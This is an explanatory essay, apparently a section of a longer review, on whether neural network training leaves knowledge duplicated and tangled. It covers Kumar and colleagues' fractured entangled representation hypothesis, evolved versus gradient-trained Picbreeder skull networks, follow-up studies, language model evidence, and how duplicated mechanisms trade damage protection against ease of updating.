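Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs. In Wagner's account, drifting through a neutral network helps because a population can find only what lies one mutation away. Gradient descent instead calculates which direction reduces the error, so it can find a useful change that random guessing would almost never find. A model can therefore learn easily even if very few random changes would improve it, so solution density could underestimate how easily it takes on new abilities.

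Fine-tuning also has a definite goal, such as learning a set of new facts, so Wagner's result for reaching a chosen target is more relevant to it than the result for finding new shapes in general. Robustness made almost no difference to reaching a target. A robust model may still keep more of what it already knows during fine-tuning, but this protection against forgetting has little to do with drifting towards new possibilities. The earlier success in fine-tuning only the "degenerate" knowledge neurons also concerned where to apply gradient updates, so it does not support the biological account.

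Ordinary training also lacks evolution's population of competing variants. RandOpt has variation and selection, but only for one round, and the selected variants have no offspring. Evolution strategies is somewhat closer to biology because each round starts from the result of the last, but it combines the successful changes into one set of weights instead of letting separate lineages compete.

Gan and Isola compare pretraining to the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours genomes that let an animal learn quickly during its lifetime, because animals that learn well leave more offspring. Pretraining, however, rewards only accurate prediction, so if small changes to a pretrained model's weights produce useful variants, that is a side effect. A closer analogy would be to pretrain many slightly different models, keep those that are easiest to fine-tune, and start the next round from copies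 of them.

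## Whether training leaves knowledge duplicated and tangled

Pretraining rewards a model for accurate predictions, regardless of how its weights produce them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional training therefore tends to leave knowledge duplicated and tangled, even in networks whose output is perfect. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They see the duplication as a defect, whereas researchers who study degeneracy see having several ways to do a job as a strength.

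Suppose a network draws a face. Its knowledge of eyes is unified if one mechanism draws both eyes, and fractured if a separate mechanism draws each eye. The network is factored if the mouth can widen without changing the eyes, and entangled if widening the mouth also distorts them.

Redundant parts can replace one another, but the fractured pieces that Kumar and colleagues call redundant cannot. A network that draws left and right eyes with separate mechanisms has learned the same thing twice, yet the left-eye mechanism cannot take over when the right-eye one fails.

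### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. It showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program made random changes to produce the next generation. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. According to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), the site ran from 2008 to about 2016, and its surviving archive contains 9,758 published pictures.

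A small network draws each picture one pixel at a time. It mainly takes in the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and it outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. A hidden unit's activity at every pixel also forms a picture, which shows exactly what that unit computes. Some units apply a bell curve to their input. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so one such unit can make everything computed from its output symmetric.

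Kumar and colleagues converted an evolved network that draws a skull into an ordinary layered network that performs the same calculation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to match the skull's colours at all 65,536 pixels. The two networks' pictures look identical.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different hidden units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most hidden units show irregular, fine-grained patterns that look little like a skull, and symmetry appears only at the output.

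Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, varying a weight distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. They chose which examples to print but published all the others too. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and one weight in the evolved apple network only swings the stem.

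The trained network might be well organised along directions that run across many units, like some of the networks that Saha and colleagues studied. To check this, Kumar and colleagues rotated each layer's activity to line up with its main directions of variation, but this made the trained network look only slightly tidier. When they changed groups of weights in random directions, the evolved network's skull image still varied coherently, while the trained network's lost its structure. A rotated copy of the evolved network should have passed this second test, so a simple rotation probably cannot explain the difference.

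These results are good evidence of entanglement but weaker evidence of fracture. Kumar and colleagues infer from the pictures and the weight changes that the trained network handles the two halves of the skull separately. A more direct test would be to remove the units that matter most for the left eye socket and check whether the network still draws the right one.

### Why the networks might differ

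The two networks also had very different histories. The skull's ancestors became symmetric early on, and some looked like faces before any looked like a skull. The evolved network inherited parts that had already been useful in other pictures, whereas the trained network learned only the finished skull. (A series of related pictures resembles the changing goals that can produce modules.)

Selection on Picbreeder also favoured the property tested by changing the weights. Each new generation consisted of randomly altered networks, so a network whose alterations produced interesting pictures was more likely to have descendants. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives this as a reason for the evolved networks' organisation. Gradient descent on a single picture does not select for this property.

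Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent alone. They cite an earlier experiment in which networks evolved specifically to reproduce Picbreeder pictures had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the route to a picture may matter more than the learning method. Training a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, in order, and then examining its units could test this.

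Most of the follow-up work shares authors with the original paper. An exception is *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which used the same three pictures. When the researchers kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the remaining weights, gradient descent produced partly symmetric units. They also pruned ordinary trained networks by finding pairs of units with nearly the same activity, removing one of each pair, and retraining. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its units became more orderly. Three standard pruning methods did not make the units more orderly at the same size. Removing near-duplicates may therefore help a network become organised, although the number of layers also had to be right.

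Their score for organisation is the share of weights that can change slightly while an AI model still recognises the picture. A weight that does nothing would count towards it, so the score partly measures robustness to weight changes rather than organisation.

Earle and colleagues reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. When they varied the weights of a network that had evolved to draw a skull, the image changed smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, but no weight controlled only the mouth or an eye. The new skull was also cruder than the original, so it is unclear whether the lack of such weights is due to replacing the human choosers.

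Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but added a reward for activity that is easy to compress. A second network compresses the main network's activity while the main network learns its task. On the butterfly, this produced more regular units, though not in every run. One of the successful networks had many redundant units, so a network can be regular and still contain duplicates.

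They then trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap around after 96. With ordinary weight decay, the transformer memorised these problems within about a thousand steps but typically needed 98,000 to solve at least 99% of the other half. The fastest version of the new method needed 8,000. Some versions in which the second network was random and never learned were two to three times as fast as ordinary training, so part of the gain may come from any pressure to simplify activity. The experiment shows that regular activity can help a small transformer to generalise, but it did not measure whether the transformer stored anything twice.

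### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues compare the skull image to everything a language model can do, because the image shows the small network's output for every pixel. However, the skull network is given the right answer for every pixel during training, so it loses nothing by learning the two halves of the skull separately. A language model encounters addition in far more combinations than it could memorise, and a shared mechanism would reduce its errors on new text. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough varied data might unify a network, and suggest testing this by training one on two, four or eight skulls.

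Their evidence from language models consists mostly of paired prompts. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence.

Errors like these can have other causes. GPT-3 might have used the same mechanism for both sums and failed at an earlier step, such as picking out the numbers. Replacing a word in a sentence can also make the words around it ungrammatical, which doesn't happen with a list of numbers. For example, when GPT-4o replaced "I" with "we", it changed "am" to "are" as well.

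More recent evidence is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that did not affect meaning. They also cite several studies that found orderly patterns in language models' activity for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may have unified knowledge of well-covered topics and fractured knowledge of others.

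*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that a transformer can keep its beliefs about independent factors in separate, orthogonal subspaces. This would take far fewer dimensions than tracking every combination of their states. Five factors with three possible states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but separate subspaces need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, two per factor because each factor's three probabilities add up to 1. This arrangement would be evidence against entanglement but not against fracture, since a model could still store the same factor in two places.

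As of early December 2026, there was no known direct test of the hypothesis in a large language model. Do and colleagues left out transformers because it is unclear what a well-organised solution would look like in one.

Some relevant evidence comes from research on other questions. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying rare and common words were largely interchangeable, which counts against fracture on that task. Different wordings of a fact often involve different neurons, as the hypothesis would predict, but features carried over between wordings much better than neurons did. Some of the apparent fracture may therefore come from looking at single neurons. Gan and Isola found that random weight changes often improve large models, which fits poorly with the idea that most small changes would break a model's knowledge.

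A direct test could ablate the components that a model uses to add pencils. This should also stop the model from adding chickens if addition is unified, but not if it is fractured. Damage to unrelated abilities, such as grammar, would be a sign of entanglement. The usual checks for backups and random damage would also apply.

### The edge of human knowledge

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where training data is sparse, because a model may fail to apply a principle outside the contexts where it learned it. They predict language models will be clumsy with new material at the edge of human knowledge.

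Since then, AI has solved several famous open problems. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof-checking program. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers in the same way as the better-known determinant but without minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The same post covers a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on how to connect a network using links with the smallest total weight. Their algorithm makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the network's size, a combination researchers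 had sought for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

These results contradict the general prediction, because a model that was clumsy with everything new could not have produced them. A narrower version could still be true. Mathematics has a large literature and its proofs can be checked, so models may have learned its methods unusually well. They might still struggle in fields with little written material and no quick way to check an answer. But Kumar and colleagues did not specify which fields would cause trouble or how badly models would do, so it is too easy to make an exception for each success. A more informative test would take a method that a model already uses well in one field and set equally difficult problems that need the same method in a more obscure field. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do worse on these problems.

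The proofs also do not show that the models' knowledge is unified. The two skull networks give the same output for every pixel, so nobody could tell them apart from their pictures. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can agree on all the observed data but respond differently when someone intervenes on them.

Outputs far from the training data are somewhat better evidence. Lehman and Stanley discuss networks trained to calculate |x|, the size of x without its sign, for x between −1 and 1. Most such networks give wrong answers outside that range, while a network built by hand to treat both signs alike stays correct for any x. Solving a new mathematical problem therefore suggests that a model has learned something general. But the model could have learned several overlapping general methods, or the same method more than once, and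 still write a correct proof.

### When a copy helps and when it hurts

Lehman and Stanley tested whether unified networks forget less. Their hand-built network calculates |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and passes the sum through weights that both sides share. They fine-tuned it only on positive x, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and then restoring it, and repeated this cycle 20 times. They then measured its error on negative x. It had forgotten much less than networks trained from scratch, provided that the slope changed in small steps. It had no advantage with a zigzag target, which does not fit the network's structure.

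The Picbreeder networks behaved similarly. After 30 rounds of fine-tuning on part of the picture to make the skull's mouth open and close, the evolved network still drew the rest of the face well, while the trained network had badly corrupted it. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, both networks forgot a lot. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more on every task. Lehman and Stanley think that fine-tuning turns spare units into local fixes that ignore the network's overall organisation.

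But a completely fractured network could also pass the test with |x|. Suppose it calculates

y = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

with a separate slope for each side. Fine-tuning on positive x changes a and never touches b, so the network remembers the negative side perfectly. Fracture alone therefore does not cause forgetting, although entanglement can. The disadvantage of separate slopes is that a lesson learned on one side never reaches the other. That is a problem if the new slope should apply to both sides, but useful if only one side should change.

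A simple calculation shows how duplicating a mechanism affects both protection against damage and ease of change. Suppose a model needs addition for shopping, physics and calculus. Each mechanism it uses for addition has a 90% chance of surviving some damage and a 90% chance that an update reaches it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Addition still works in all three contexts after damage | Update reaches every mechanism |
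|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | 90% | 90% |
| Three interchangeable copies | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| A separate mechanism for each context | 72.9% | 72.9% |

Interchangeable copies protect much better, but they are harder to update, and any copy the update misses may keep producing the old answer. Separate mechanisms are just as hard to update and more likely to leave at least one context without addition. But damage to one leaves the others working, so the chance of losing addition in all three contexts is only 0.1%, compared with 10% for a shared mechanism.

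Research on degeneracy mostly concerns parts that can replace one another, while Kumar and colleagues mostly study parts that cannot, so both could be right about the effects of duplication. Which case applies to a language model depends on whether one mechanism takes over when another fails, which Kumar and colleagues' experiments did not test.

In language models, the difficulty of updating duplicated knowledge is easier to see than the protection duplication provides. In the earlier experiments on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA3, after a fact was changed or erased in one wording, the model could still give the old answer when asked in another. This is a nuisance when correcting an error and a more serious problem when trying to remove private information.
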